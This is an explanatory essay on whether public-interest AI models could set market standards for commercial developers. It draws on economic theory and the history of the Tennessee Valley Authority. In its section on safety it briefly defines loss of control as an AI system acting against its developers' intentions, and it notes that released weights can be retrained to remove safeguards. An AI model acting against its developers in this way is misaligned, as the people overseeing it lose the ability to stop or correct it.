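# Public-interest AI models as a means of setting market standards for responsible development

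## Public-interest AI models and the standard-setting claim

A public-interest AI model is a language model that a nonprofit, a university or a public body builds for a stated public purpose rather than for profit. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT; they learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Companies build the best-known ones to earn revenue. Since the early 2020s, governments and philanthropies have paid for a smaller number of non-commercial models. One of the many reasons supporters give for this spending is that a good public model would oblige commercial developers to raise their standards.

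In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, written for the Brookings Institution, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) predicted that federally funded models would offer "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices". Corporate developers "would have to match or exceed" that baseline to compete, they argued.

They proposed a new federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, modelled on the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. It would mainly build and maintain foundation models (large general models that others adapt to particular tasks) and offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable cost. For scale, they pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023, when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees. The agency could hire private contractors, and it might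 run a basic chatbot or image generator itself, leaving the market for specialised products to companies. The government would still decide which data to train on, what feedback to give the model, and whose interests to put first when limiting harm.

Under the proposal's ethical standards, training data would come from public domain works, content the government had licensed, and data citizens had agreed to share for the purpose. US employment law and good public-sector practice would protect workers. Sanders and colleagues contrasted this with the treatment of gig workers in Kenya, who suffered greatly from giving feedback on the most disturbing inputs and outputs of corporate models.

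Sanders and colleagues gave no data on how companies react to a public rival, and reported no case in which a company had changed its data or labour practices because a public competitor existed. They argued by analogy with roads, the postal service and the public option in health care, a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. They also drew a warning from search, social media and ride-hailing, where in their account the winning firms exploited their users once they dominated the market. Their claim was a prediction about an agency that did not exist. Schneier softened it later that March in a shorter version, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, which said that public models "could offer" the baseline, where the Brookings essay had "would". In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) based their case on the danger that concentrated power and wealth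 pose to democracy, and left out the line about matching or exceeding the baseline.

Opponents dispute the premise that a government could build a competitive model. By June 2026 the columnist Ezra Klein had proposed a government-built "public option" model, and Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argued that a state developer would have to bid against the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, and that its model would be obsolete before it was finished. He added that whoever held power would decide which sources and values the model favoured. If he is right about obsolescence, the public model would not set a standard that companies needed to match.

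### Kinds of model and who pays for them

In arguments about public AI, people often fail to distinguish who builds a model, and why, from how much of it the builder gives away.

"Public-interest" describes who builds a model and for what purpose. One example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The Swiss Confederation funds it, according to *Apertus* (2025), an announcement from USI, the university in Lugano.

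A model is open-weight if its developer releases the trained parameters for anyone to download. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret. Meta's Llama is a familiar example, and Meta both pays for it and sets the terms. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, points out that Llama's custom licence falls short of accepted open-source standards.

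A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, so others can inspect and rebuild it. Sieker and colleagues found that very few leading models qualified, and named OLMo 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as one that did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

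These labels sometimes overlap. Apertus and OLMo are both public-interest and fully open. SEA-LION, which a Singapore government programme develops for Southeast Asian languages, is also a public-interest model, but Sanders and Schneier note that its recent versions mostly adapt open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, companies that do not disclose their training data. A public purpose therefore does not guarantee that the builder knows where the data came from.

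Funding for these models also mixes public and private sources. Taxpayers fund Apertus, SEA-LION and ALIA, a model for Spain's official languages from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The Allen Institute, which develops OLMo, depends on Google and Nvidia for computing power, so Sieker and colleagues put OLMo one level below ALIA on their six-level scale of "publicness". Current AI, a nonprofit that began at the 2025 Paris AI summit, has $400 million in commitments, and its backers include France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). It is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years (EPFL, *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*). Commercial developers thus help pay for some of the models that are meant to hold them to higher standards. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI*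 (2024) estimated that nonprofit labs had together put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI research and models, compared with hundreds of billions of dollars for private AI.

### What counts as responsible practice

The "baseline" of Sanders and colleagues combines things a buyer can observe with things a buyer can't. A customer sees the price on the invoice and can judge much of the quality from the answers, but can't tell from the answers what the annotators earned or whether the developer had a right to the training data. For the standard-setting claim, responsible practice means any costly step that a developer takes for the sake of people other than the buyer, or that goes beyond what the buyer can check. There are at least four kinds of responsible practice, and evidence about one kind doesn't apply well to the others.

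Public-interest developers stress *data sourcing* most, and it has several possible standards. The lowest is to avoid pirated material, which not every developer has done. Sieker and colleagues recount that developers trained early models on Books3, a collection of 183,000 books from pirate websites, and that Meta reportedly used a similar repository as late as 2024. A stricter standard is to respect opt-outs, which are machine-readable requests (usually in a file called robots.txt) in which website owners ask AI companies not to collect their pages for training. A still stricter standard is to use only material whose owners have agreed, and a developer may also pay them.

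The 2024 Brookings proposal stood near the strict end of that scale. Apertus, which Sanders and Schneier call the most advanced public model, stands lower. Its developers removed documents whose owners had opted out, but they do not appear ready to pay creators. Some commercial developers already do more on payment, having started to license some creators' content. Outsiders can gather evidence on data sourcing by examining the data when a developer publishes it. Researchers can also train otherwise identical models with and without the disputed material and compare the results.

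*Disclosure* means publishing what went into a model, how its makers trained it and how it performed in tests. This is the easiest kind to observe, since a developer either has published a document or has not. Sieker and colleagues describe checklists of up to sixteen components, from training code to dataset descriptions, which an observer can use to track a company from year to year. Disclosure also has drawbacks for developers, because rivals can learn from their training methods and copyright plaintiffs can use their lists of sources.

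*Labour* covers the pay and treatment of the people who label data and rate a model's answers. Schneier and Sanders also credit Apertus on this point, writing in Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) that its makers did not use poorly paid labour from the Global South. Such statements are hard for outsiders to verify because wages cannot be determined from a model's weights, and a company may hire its annotators through contractors. The evidence therefore tends to come from journalists and the workers themselves.

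*Safety* covers two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, for instance by attacking computer networks. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. A public model well behind the frontier (the most capable models of its time) can show that lawful data are enough to train something useful. But because both dangers grow with a model's capabilities, it cannot show what it costs to make a much stronger model safe.

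Safety can also conflict with openness. Once a model's weights are public, other people can retrain it and undo behaviour its makers trained into it. The search company Perplexity retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, and a user with worse intentions could remove a safeguard the same way.

Sanders and colleagues said little about safety in this sense. Their essay mentions misinformation, harms during deployment and licences for sensitive uses such as policing, but not loss of control. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and practitioners, went somewhat further in its white paper. It warned that firms under financial pressure might cut safety work first, as some had already cut their ethics teams, and suggested that public developers could set high standards for safe design while private firms race one another.

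### Other reasons for wanting public models

Most of the literature on public AI discusses benefits other than changing how companies behave. One common argument is that everyone should be able to use an important technology at low cost. Another is that public models can serve particular languages. AI Sweden, for instance, built GPT-SW3 to work in Swedish and other Nordic languages. National independence has recently become a more prominent argument, and in their essay on Canada Schneier and Sanders argued that the country should not depend on American firms for essential services. A public model could achieve all of these goals without changing how OpenAI and Google behave. Evidence that Swiss hospitals or Swedish schools like their national model would therefore not support the standard-setting claim.

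The main published proposals differ a good deal in how far they rely on competition.

The Mozilla Foundation's main argument, in *Public AI*, the summary of its 2024 paper, is that a market left alone will serve a narrow set of profitable uses and neglect others, such as detecting illegal mining. In the post that launched the paper, Mozilla also wrote that public and private products "create market pressure on each other to be more trustworthy", which is close to the claim of Sanders and colleagues. But Mozilla did not rely on market pressure alone. According to Tech Brew (2024), its policy list also included antitrust action, financial incentives for public AI and protections for workers.

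The Public AI Network defines public AI by three features: public access, public accountability, and permanence, which means funding and control that keep the resource public for good. Its case for public AI rests partly on competition. It argues that a public option would set "a dependable price and quality floor" and put pressure on the big companies, because consumers would always have another good provider. That floor does not include ethics. Its white paper discusses norms in a separate passage, in which public developers work out good practices that others then adopt or are required to follow.

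A third proposal comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. According to the summary by Sieker and colleagues, the group expects competition to lower prices, because private contractors will have to charge the government less if it can build AI in-house. The group proposes governing the conduct of powerful companies through legal rules like those for public utilities.

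Sieker and colleagues reject the competitive aim. They write that the goal of policy "should not be to create competing infrastructures to commercial systems", and they suspect that any plan to reshape the AI market through public investment is unrealistic while a few firms hold so much power. They would rather reduce dependence on those firms. But they still want at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best proprietary systems, which is roughly what the competitive argument would need as well.

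Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, also make a case for public AI that does not depend on competition. They worry that free weights are of little use to people who lack the computing power to run them, so they ask for public money to host and maintain models, and for institutions that answer to the public. They also want governments to encourage or require companies to make commitments on openness and safety. They do give public models some influence over practice. Answering the objection that regulation is a better tool than public investment, they say that public AI supports regulation by "demonstrating and institutionalizing best practices", which does not require anyone to switch products.

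Of these authors, only Sanders, Schneier and Eisen say explicitly that competition would force companies to match a public model's ethics as well as its price.

### How a public model could act on companies

The same writings contain, sometimes only in passing, four different routes from a public model to a change in a company's conduct.

- Customers leave. A person, firm or agency that dislikes how a company behaves moves to the public model, or credibly threatens to, and the company changes its conduct to keep the revenue. Economists call this pressure market discipline. It is the route in the Brookings essay, and the Vanderbilt proposal applies it to the government as a customer.

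- Someone shows that a practice is feasible. A company may say that nobody can train a useful model on lawful data, or that doing so would cost too much. A public developer then does it and publishes the method and the bill. "Switzerland has shown this to be possible", Schneier and Sanders wrote of public AI in their essay on Canada. The Apertus team took a similar view of its own work: according to The Decoder, a technology news site, it did not try to match the budgets of the leading firms and wanted to set a standard for trustworthy AI.

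- Regulators or courts adopt the example. An official who drafts a rule, or a judge who has to decide what a developer could reasonably have done, can point to a public body that already does it. The Public AI Network had this in mind when it wrote that good practices could be "adopted, or mandated".

- Tools and staff spread. Companies reuse the datasets, code and tests that public projects release, and people who learned their trade in a public laboratory take its habits to their next employer. The Public AI Network hopes for a "virtuous revolving door" between public institutions, regulators and private firms. Tan and colleagues see a less welcome side to the same traffic, since the value of tools and techniques that volunteers contribute often ends up with the large firms that keep their own models closed.

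## When a non-commercial rival changes what companies do

The argument that customers will force companies to match a public model's ethics fits into one line of arithmetic. Give every language model three numbers: its capability q, its price p, and s, the amount of responsible practice behind it. Give every buyer a weight θ, the value that the buyer puts on one unit of responsible practice. The buyer picks the model with the highest

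q − p + θs

A buyer with θ = 0 considers only capability and price, while a buyer with a high θ will accept a weaker or more expensive model from a developer that behaves better.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a model with q = 100 to 1,000 buyers for p = 20 and takes no responsible steps, so s = 0. A public developer then releases a model with q = 70, p = 5 and s = 10. These figures are made up, and q, p and s are in a common unit, such as dollars a month.

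The company's model is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to every buyer. The public model is worth 70 − 5 + 20 = 85 to a buyer with θ = 2, who leaves the company, and 65 to a buyer with θ = 0, who stays. A buyer with θ = 1.5 is indifferent, because ten units of responsible practice are worth 15 points to that buyer, which is how far the public model trails on capability and price combined.

The company can respond by matching the practice. This example assumes that the practice is all or nothing, that matching it costs 3 per buyer, and that the company otherwise keeps the whole 20 it charges. Matching costs 3,000 for all 1,000 buyers, and each lost buyer costs 20. Matching therefore raises profit only if more than 150 buyers, or 15%, would otherwise leave.

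The company could also cut its price. Buyers with θ = 2 get 85 from the public model, so a cut from 20 to 15 brings the company level with it (assume that buyers stay put when there is nothing to choose between the two). That costs 5 per buyer, which is more than the 3 for matching. But if matching cost 6, the price cut would be the better reply, and standards would not rise. Out of a possible 20,000, the company would have left:

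| Company's reply | 10% of buyers would leave | 20% would leave | 40% would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Cut the price by 5 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Match, at a cost of 3 per buyer | 17,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Match, at a cost of 6 per buyer | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

When 10% of customers would leave for the rival, the company does best to let them go. If matching the rival costs 6, the company also lets them go when 20% would leave, but it cuts its price when 40% would.

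The analysis so far assumes that every buyer knows what each developer did. If half of the buyers who care (θ = 2) cannot observe s, that half will compare only capability and price, and stay. Only the other half would leave, so matching is profitable only if more than 30% of all buyers care.

The public model's capability matters even more. If its q falls from 70 to 65, buyers with θ = 2 value it at 80, the same as the company's model, and nobody leaves. The capability gap (the difference in performance between the public model and the best commercial one) is then large enough to remove all the pressure on the company, even though the public developer behaves as well as before. Real buyers' θ would vary, so the pressure would fade more gradually.

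Two of the assumptions exaggerate or otherwise distort the result. Companies do not keep the whole price as profit, because running a large model costs money. If serving a buyer cost 8, the company would lose only 12 when a buyer left, and the threshold would rise from 15% to 25%.

The all-or-nothing assumption has the opposite effect. If the company can adopt a practice in part, it needs only s = 2.5 to keep the buyers with θ = 2, since 80 + 5 = 85. At 0.3 per unit, that costs 0.75 per buyer and is worthwhile once 3.75% of buyers would otherwise leave. Even at 0.6 per unit, it is much cheaper than the price cut. A company therefore responds sooner when it can adopt a practice in part, but it adopts only a quarter of the practice. Data sourcing is partly like this, since a developer can stop using pirated books and still ignore opt-outs.

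### How far a company follows an ethical rival

The published model closest to this example is about fair trade. *On ethical product differentiation*, by Becchetti and Solferino, starts with a monopolist that buys raw materials cheaply from poor producers. A second seller then enters, makes no profit, and passes extra money to the producers, as fair-trade importers do. Buyers are placed on a line from 0 to 1 by how strict their ethical standards are. Someone who buys a product below their own standard feels psychological discomfort in proportion to the distance, but buying above it causes none.

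If the monopolist cannot change its ethics, it cuts its price. Its best price is halfway between its own break-even price and the newcomer's. Poor producers gain from the newcomer's sales, but the monopolist treats its own suppliers as before.

When the monopolist can change price and ethics together, its choice depends on how the cost to buyers of falling short of their standards compares, per unit of distance, with its own cost of moving towards the newcomer. If the buyers' cost is lower, the monopolist copies nothing and competes on price. If it is higher, the monopolist moves to about half the newcomer's standard and charges slightly less. In a version of the model where the monopolist fixes its price before its ethics, it moves far less, going only an eighth of the way even when the buyers' cost is double its own.

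The outcome also depends on who sets standards first. A company that sets its standards before an expected ethical rival arrives always imitates that rival to some degree, because raising its own standard pushes the rival to adopt stricter standards and higher prices, which lets the company charge more too. An ethical producer that has to move first and expects no imitation lowers its own standard to avoid losing too many customers. A public developer required to win users would be tempted to do the same.

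Later papers from the same group added complications. *Contagious "Social Market Enterprises"* (Becchetti and Gianfreda, 2007) made the company pay to advertise its ethical position and still found that it imitates a fair trader that enters the market. *The socially responsible choice in a duopolistic market* (Becchetti, Palestini and colleagues, 2014) followed the two sellers over time. Matching raises the company's costs at once but also builds up what the paper calls "ethical capital", so a company might match if it is patient enough.

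This is the best theoretical support for the standard-setting claim, and it rests on generous assumptions. Becchetti and Solferino assume that buyers see each seller's ethics accurately, and they leave out differences in quality. A fair-trade banana is about as good as any other. Even so, they report that fair-trade goods held only about 2.7% of the Dutch coffee market and 2.5% of the German tea market in 2000, though they reached 15% of the Swiss banana market.

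### Public and private sellers competing on quality

Another branch of economics, the study of mixed duopolies, focuses on quality and does not consider ethics. A mixed duopoly is a market with one public seller and one private seller, such as a town with a state school and a fee-paying school.

*Price-Quality Competition in a Mixed Duopoly* (Klumpp and Su, 2018) models a market with one public and one private firm, in which the private firm normally sells the better and more expensive product. Buyers differ in income, and richer ones will pay more for quality. In the baseline numerical example, the public firm's quality is 0.15, the private firm's is 0.293, and the private firm serves the richest 27.9% of the population.

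Halving the public firm's price has opposite effects on the private firm's quality, depending on who pays for the cut. If outside money covers the loss and public quality stays the same, the private firm loses customers and raises its quality to 0.323. If the public firm pays by halving its own quality, the private firm's quality falls to 0.206 and its share of the population grows to 36%. People who are nearly indifferent between the two firms are fairly well off and care about quality. A worse public product makes them less likely to leave the private firm, so it can save money by lowering its quality without losing them. Raising public quality by half with outside money has the largest effect on the private firm, increasing its quality to 0.400.

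Klumpp and Su conclude that the quality of the public product, more than its price, restrains the private firm. The exact results depend on simplifying assumptions about tastes and the distribution of incomes, but the reasoning also applies to language models. A government that made its model free by spending less on capability would put less pressure on companies.

Better public quality can also lead a private rival to offer lower quality. When Klumpp and Su let the private firm choose any position in the market, it sometimes chose a lower quality than the public firm. It then charged half the public price, offered a quality of zero, and sold to people who could not afford the public product. The zero is partly an artefact of their assumption that people who are indifferent between a worthless product and none at all will buy it. In their simulations, the private firm took the lower position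 when the government cared little about inequality and set a high price and quality for its own product. Once the government's concern for poorer buyers passed a certain level, the two sellers abruptly switched positions, and the private firm offered the higher quality.

Something similar can happen with ethics. If 10% of buyers leave the company in the worked example and it does nothing, all its remaining customers have θ = 0. The people who would have complained now use the public model. A careful public model might serve a hospital or a court very well while everyone else uses a commercial product whose makers have less reason than before to take care.

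Other theorists disagree about which way the private firm moves. Kitahara and Matsumura, in *Mixed Duopoly, Product Differentiation and Competition*, find that it places itself too close to the public firm. Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, find that the same market can have several outcomes, with the public firm offering higher quality in some and the private firm in others. American universities show both patterns: the best ones in the Northeast are private, while many public universities in California are better than private colleges. When quality in Laine and Ma's model departs from the ideal, it is either too low at both firms or too high at both. This result does not support the expectation that a public entrant will raise quality across a market regardless of its own quality.

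Ghandour's *Quality Competition in Regulated Markets* studies services such as health care, where the public provider charges a regulated price. It finds that stronger competition could raise or lower public quality, and had more scope to reduce private quality. The most encouraging result comes from the model in *Mixed oligopoly, vertical product differentiation and fixed quality-dependent costs*, where a market with one public and one private firm always serves society better than one with two private firms. The mixed market also seems to work better than a legal minimum standard of quality. But buyers in that model, as in the others, respond to quality they can see, so these results apply much more to q than to s.

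### Practices that buyers cannot see

A buyer can judge some goods, such as clothes, before paying and others, such as wine, only after using them (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not be able to judge even after using them. Car repairs are the standard example. An owner whose car runs after a repair still does not know whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

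*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models when competition keeps sellers honest about what a customer needs. In the model, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one, and only the seller can tell which. Competition produces honest service at cost if customers are alike, have to stay with the seller who made the diagnosis, and are protected by verifiability, liability, or both. Verifiability means that customers can prove which treatment they received. Liability prevents a seller from providing a cheap treatment that fails to fix the problem.

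Without either safeguard, sellers always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they will not pay much. Competition then drives the price down to the cost of the cheap treatment, but it does not improve the quality that customers cannot check. If the cheap treatment is not worth having, trade stops altogether.

Similarly, if customers can neither check a developer's claim that it trained on lawful data nor punish a false one, the developer earns nothing extra by making the claim true. Buyers can check the training data of a fully open public model, but that doesn't show them what data a company used. A company gains by matching the public model's practice only if buyers can check the company too, perhaps through an outside auditor.

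Buyers who check a developer's practices can also protect those who don't. A developer that trains one model for everybody cannot vary its training data by customer, so a bank that insists on lawful data protects its own customers and every other user. This is why the worked example has a threshold of 30% and does not fail whenever half of the buyers who care are uninformed. The protection disappears where a company can vary a practice from customer to customer, for example by giving big clients stricter privacy terms. Surgeons can likewise treat knowledgeable patients differently, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo any of seven major operations.

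Reputation can partly substitute for checking. A developer that hopes to keep its customers for years has more to lose from being caught cheating than a motorway mechanic who rarely sees the same driver twice. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that other theorists have found cases in which concern for reputation makes the market work worse. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, who reviewed later research, say a seller's moral motives also affect its behaviour.

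Buyers who cannot check a product may look at who sells it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this helps explain why nonprofits exist. A nonprofit cannot legally pay its surplus to owners, so its managers have less to gain from cheating, and buyers who cannot judge quality have a reason to prefer it. This is called the contract-failure theory because an ordinary contract fails when one side cannot tell whether the other has kept it.

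If buyers do think this way, a public developer will win customers more easily, but its success will not improve companies' practices. In the worked example, suppose buyers trust the public developer's claims about s but not the company's. If the company spent 3 per buyer to match the public developer, it would win nobody back. It would do better to cut its price or let those buyers go.

Legal scholars have also attacked the theory itself. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that Hansmann's followers make a methodological mistake when they compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts contract failure as a partial explanation for charities funded by donations, because donors cannot see what their money does, but rejects it for nonprofits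 that serve paying customers. Hansmann himself thought the effect was much weaker for nonprofits funded by sales. Most public-interest models are funded by grants and taxes, so the theory may better explain why a government should trust a public laboratory with money than why a customer should switch to its model.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Even if every developer published its practices and every buyer read and understood them, the mechanism could still fail, because θ measures how much the buyer cares, and the buyer may not be the person who suffers.

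In the worked example with 10% of buyers at θ = 2, suppose the company's missing practice causes 10 units of harm to outsiders for each buyer it serves. These outsiders might be authors whose books it took, or victims of fraud that its model made easier. The company keeps 18,000 if it does nothing and 17,000 if it matches, so it does nothing. Serving its 900 remaining buyers then causes 9,000 units of harm. Spending 3,000 on the practice would have prevented far more harm than it cost, but the people who would have benefited were not customers, so they could not respond by buying elsewhere.

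Purely self-interested buyers do not solve this problem even when they are the victims. If each buyer's use of the company's model causes 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all 1,000 buyers, then each buyer bears 10 units. All of them would gladly pay 3 apiece to have the practice. But a buyer who switches alone reduces their own share of the harm by only a hundredth of a unit and gives up 15 units of capability and price, so a selfish buyer stays, however well informed. Similarly, someone who fears a large accident with an advanced AI system gains almost no protection by choosing a different chatbot, because the accident would reach them anyway.

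For some buyers, θ is below zero. A person who wants help with fraud or hacking prefers a model without safeguards, so a company that adds them loses those customers. The loss may be small, but it gives companies a reason not to add safeguards.

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats language models as quasi-public goods. In its theory, harmful side effects grow with a model's use and market share, and a company's spending on safety can offset them. The problem is that the company decides how much to spend on safety, while much of the benefit goes to others. The paper offers a framework more than a test of how companies behave.

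Governments can close the gap without relying on buyers' consciences. If the law made the company pay for the 10 units of harm per buyer, it would spend the 3 on prevention whether or not a public model existed. A government can also be a buyer with a high θ, set by policy. If the government accounted for more than 15% of the company's sales and had the right to inspect, its purchases alone could make matching profitable. A public model would help in that case by giving officials an alternative to the company.

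### A yardstick for regulators

A public model might also influence companies even if it won no customers, provided regulators used it as a point of comparison. The classic theory of such comparisons, Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), concerns the costs of monopolies whose prices a regulator sets. If the regulator just covers each firm's costs, the firm has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of other, identical firms.

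In the simplest version, the regulator pays each firm the average cost of the others. If that average is 8, a firm with costs of 10 loses 2 on every unit, but earns 1 if it cuts its costs to 7. It cannot gain by inflating its own costs, because they do not affect the price it receives. In equilibrium, every firm reduces its costs by the amount that is best for society. Shleifer thought US Medicare was already doing something very similar when it paid hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis group.

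Supporters of public enterprise use "yardstick" more loosely than Shleifer does, as when they called the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, a yardstick for private electricity rates. In Shleifer's theory, a comparison affects companies because the regulator ties money to it. Nobody sets the price of commercial language models this way. A public developer could publish what it spent on lawful data or fair wages, but companies could ignore the figure until an official wrote it into a rule or a purchasing contract.

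The comparison also has to be fair. Shleifer's method extends to firms that differ, provided the regulator can observe the differences. A company could reasonably object that the cost of a practice for a small public model is a poor guide to its cost for a system many times larger. Measuring cost alone would also be a problem, because firms can reduce costs by skimping on whatever the regulator does not measure, and responsible practice is an obvious place to skimp. A yardstick for AI would therefore have to record what a developer did as well as what it spent.

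### Data, disclosure, labour and safety

A public rival should change what companies disclose more readily than it changes their other practices, because disclosure is the easiest practice to observe and a company can publish some items and withhold others. The fair-trade models suggest that companies would imitate a public developer only partially, matching the parts of its record that are easy to disclose and withholding those that would help rivals or plaintiffs. A company with something to hide about its data or labour has another reason to disclose less, because disclosure would let buyers check its other practices.

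The prediction for data sourcing depends on who is buying. Authors and website owners bear most of the harm, so the ordinary chatbot user has little selfish reason to care. A business might care if it fears legal trouble over text that a model copied, so some buyers have a positive θ out of self-interest. But a company can cheaply address that fear by promising to pay its customers' legal costs. Like the price cut in the worked example, this keeps the customers without changing how the company sources data. A public model should therefore change how companies source data only if its capability is close to theirs, buyers can check what data each side used, and lawful data cost less than the alternatives.

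A non-commercial rival seems much less likely to improve how companies treat data annotators. Annotators take no part in the sale, and buyers cannot see their wages. Fair-trade importers, who also compete on the treatment of distant workers, can show customers public criteria and labels. Without an equivalent for annotation work, a company that raised wages could not prove it to buyers, and competitors could falsely claim to have done the same. The theory gives no reason to expect change here unless buyers can rely on audits, or a law or a large public customer requires it.

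Customers suffer directly when a model leaks their files or gives them dangerous advice, so they have good reason to leave a careless developer, and a public rival could add to that pressure. Misuse and loss of control mostly harm other people, and buyers can hardly judge a company's precautions against them, so customer pressure should be almost useless against these dangers. The customers who most need the strongest systems also cannot switch to a public model that is well behind the frontier. If a public rival did take enough revenue to matter, a company might even save money by cutting safety work that its customers would not miss, which could start a race that lowers standards.

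## Evidence from electricity, nursing homes, medicines and internet security

Governments and charities have long set up rivals to private companies, often in the hope that the companies would behave better as a result. Economists' evidence from some of these markets is strongest on price, which every customer can see, and much thinner on the kinds of conduct that supporters of public AI want to change.

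### Electricity

In 1933, the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams on the Tennessee River to improve navigation, control floods and generate electricity. It sold the electricity for much less than nearby private companies charged. In *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now*, the law professor Shelley Welton explains that President Franklin Roosevelt and his allies saw public utilities as a yardstick for judging private ones. If a private utility fell short, the threat of public power would make it improve, or a public utility would replace it.

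Roosevelt argued that public power could discipline a private utility mainly as a threat, without selling any electricity. In a 1932 campaign speech, kept by the Maine Legislature, he said that no community with good service and reasonable rates would want to build its own power plant, but that its right to vote for one would usually be enough to keep service good and rates low. He compared this right to a "birch rod" that stays in the cupboard until scolding fails.

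Alabama Power, the Tennessee Electric Power Company and other private companies near the Tennessee Valley Authority lowered their electricity rates by an average of 30%, according to the magazine Financial History (2022).

Nineteen power companies sued to stop the TVA. A federal court ruled against them after a seven-week trial in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1938). The judges accepted that the TVA's prices forced the companies to lower their own, but court records show that the companies had lost very little business by then. Officers of eleven of them said that the TVA served none of their customers, and sales at all the companies had recently reached record highs.

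The power companies had more to fear from future losses. Memphis had issued bonds to pay for its own distribution system and had signed a contract for TVA power, so the local company would lose its largest market. Knoxville and Chattanooga were considering similar steps. Electricity was unusually well suited to market discipline, because a whole city could switch at once and get the same electricity from its new supplier. A company that sells a language model to millions of separate users, most of whom would lose something by switching, has much less reason to worry.

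The price cuts also cost the companies less than they had expected. David Lilienthal, a TVA director, had predicted that cheaper electricity would lead people to use far more of it. Between 1933 and 1936, annual use doubled in most of the areas the TVA served, and Financial History reports that it also rose in private companies' areas after they cut their rates. The companies still earned respectable profits. Besides threatening the companies, the TVA had shown that a utility could sell more power at lower prices and still do well. Paying authors or annotators more would not bring an AI company extra sales in the same way.

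#### Was the yardstick fair?

The private power companies complained that the TVA was an unfair yardstick because its prices did not reflect its costs. Time magazine described how the government kept the official cost of its power low by charging much of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. Private companies had to pay interest on the full cost of their dams.

Wendell Willkie, who ran the holding company that owned Tennessee Electric Power, also complained that a city that disliked a private company's asking price could build a duplicate network with federal money. Time reported his protest that 45% of that money was a gift. Willkie thought Tennessee Electric Power was worth $120 million, while the TVA was offering $65 million. In 1939 they agreed on $78.4 million, and the TVA and 33 local public bodies and cooperatives bought the company, which removed one of the firms that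 the TVA might have disciplined.

Similar arguments continued long after the 1930s. An article from the free-market Cato Institute accepts that public utilities could charge less than private ones, but attributes much of the difference to tax exemptions and cheap loans.

These complaints matter a great deal to a regulator who wants to use the public producer's costs as a measure, but less to a customer. Memphis could save money by switching to TVA power whether or not federal taxpayers had paid for part of the dam. The TVA therefore worked as a competitor even though it was a poor measure of cost, which explains how Financial History can call the yardstick "unworkable" while describing large price cuts by private companies.

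A public AI model could lead to the same dispute. If a government lends the model's developer a supercomputer, the model's low price may attract customers, but it is weak evidence of what responsible practice would cost a company that rents its computers.

#### What economists found later

The 30% figure compares prices before and after the TVA arrived, but the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, changed much else in the industry at the same time. To separate these influences, Emmons (1997) studied utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942. His model estimated supply and demand together, because price affects how much electricity people use, and use affects what it costs to supply. He found evidence that regulation, public ownership and competition all reduced prices. His earlier article, *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*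 (1993), concluded that Roosevelt's use of competition produced better results than the traditional regulation of each utility as a natural monopoly.

Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, collected data on more than 15,000 markets, including smaller towns, that covered nearly all the electricity American households bought. For typical amounts of use, private companies charged only slightly more than public ones in 1935, and the difference was negligible by 1940.

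Kitchens and Jaworski suggest that the threat of public ownership kept private prices down everywhere, because unhappy residents could push their town to take over the service. Elections and the growth of private companies in turn limited what public utilities could charge. If this explanation is right, public ownership mattered even though the price gap was small, but the TVA deserves only part of the credit for low prices. The gap was already small in 1935, before the TVA's Norris and Wheeler power plants started up in the autumn of 1936. Private companies also knew that American towns had been able to build their own plants for decades.

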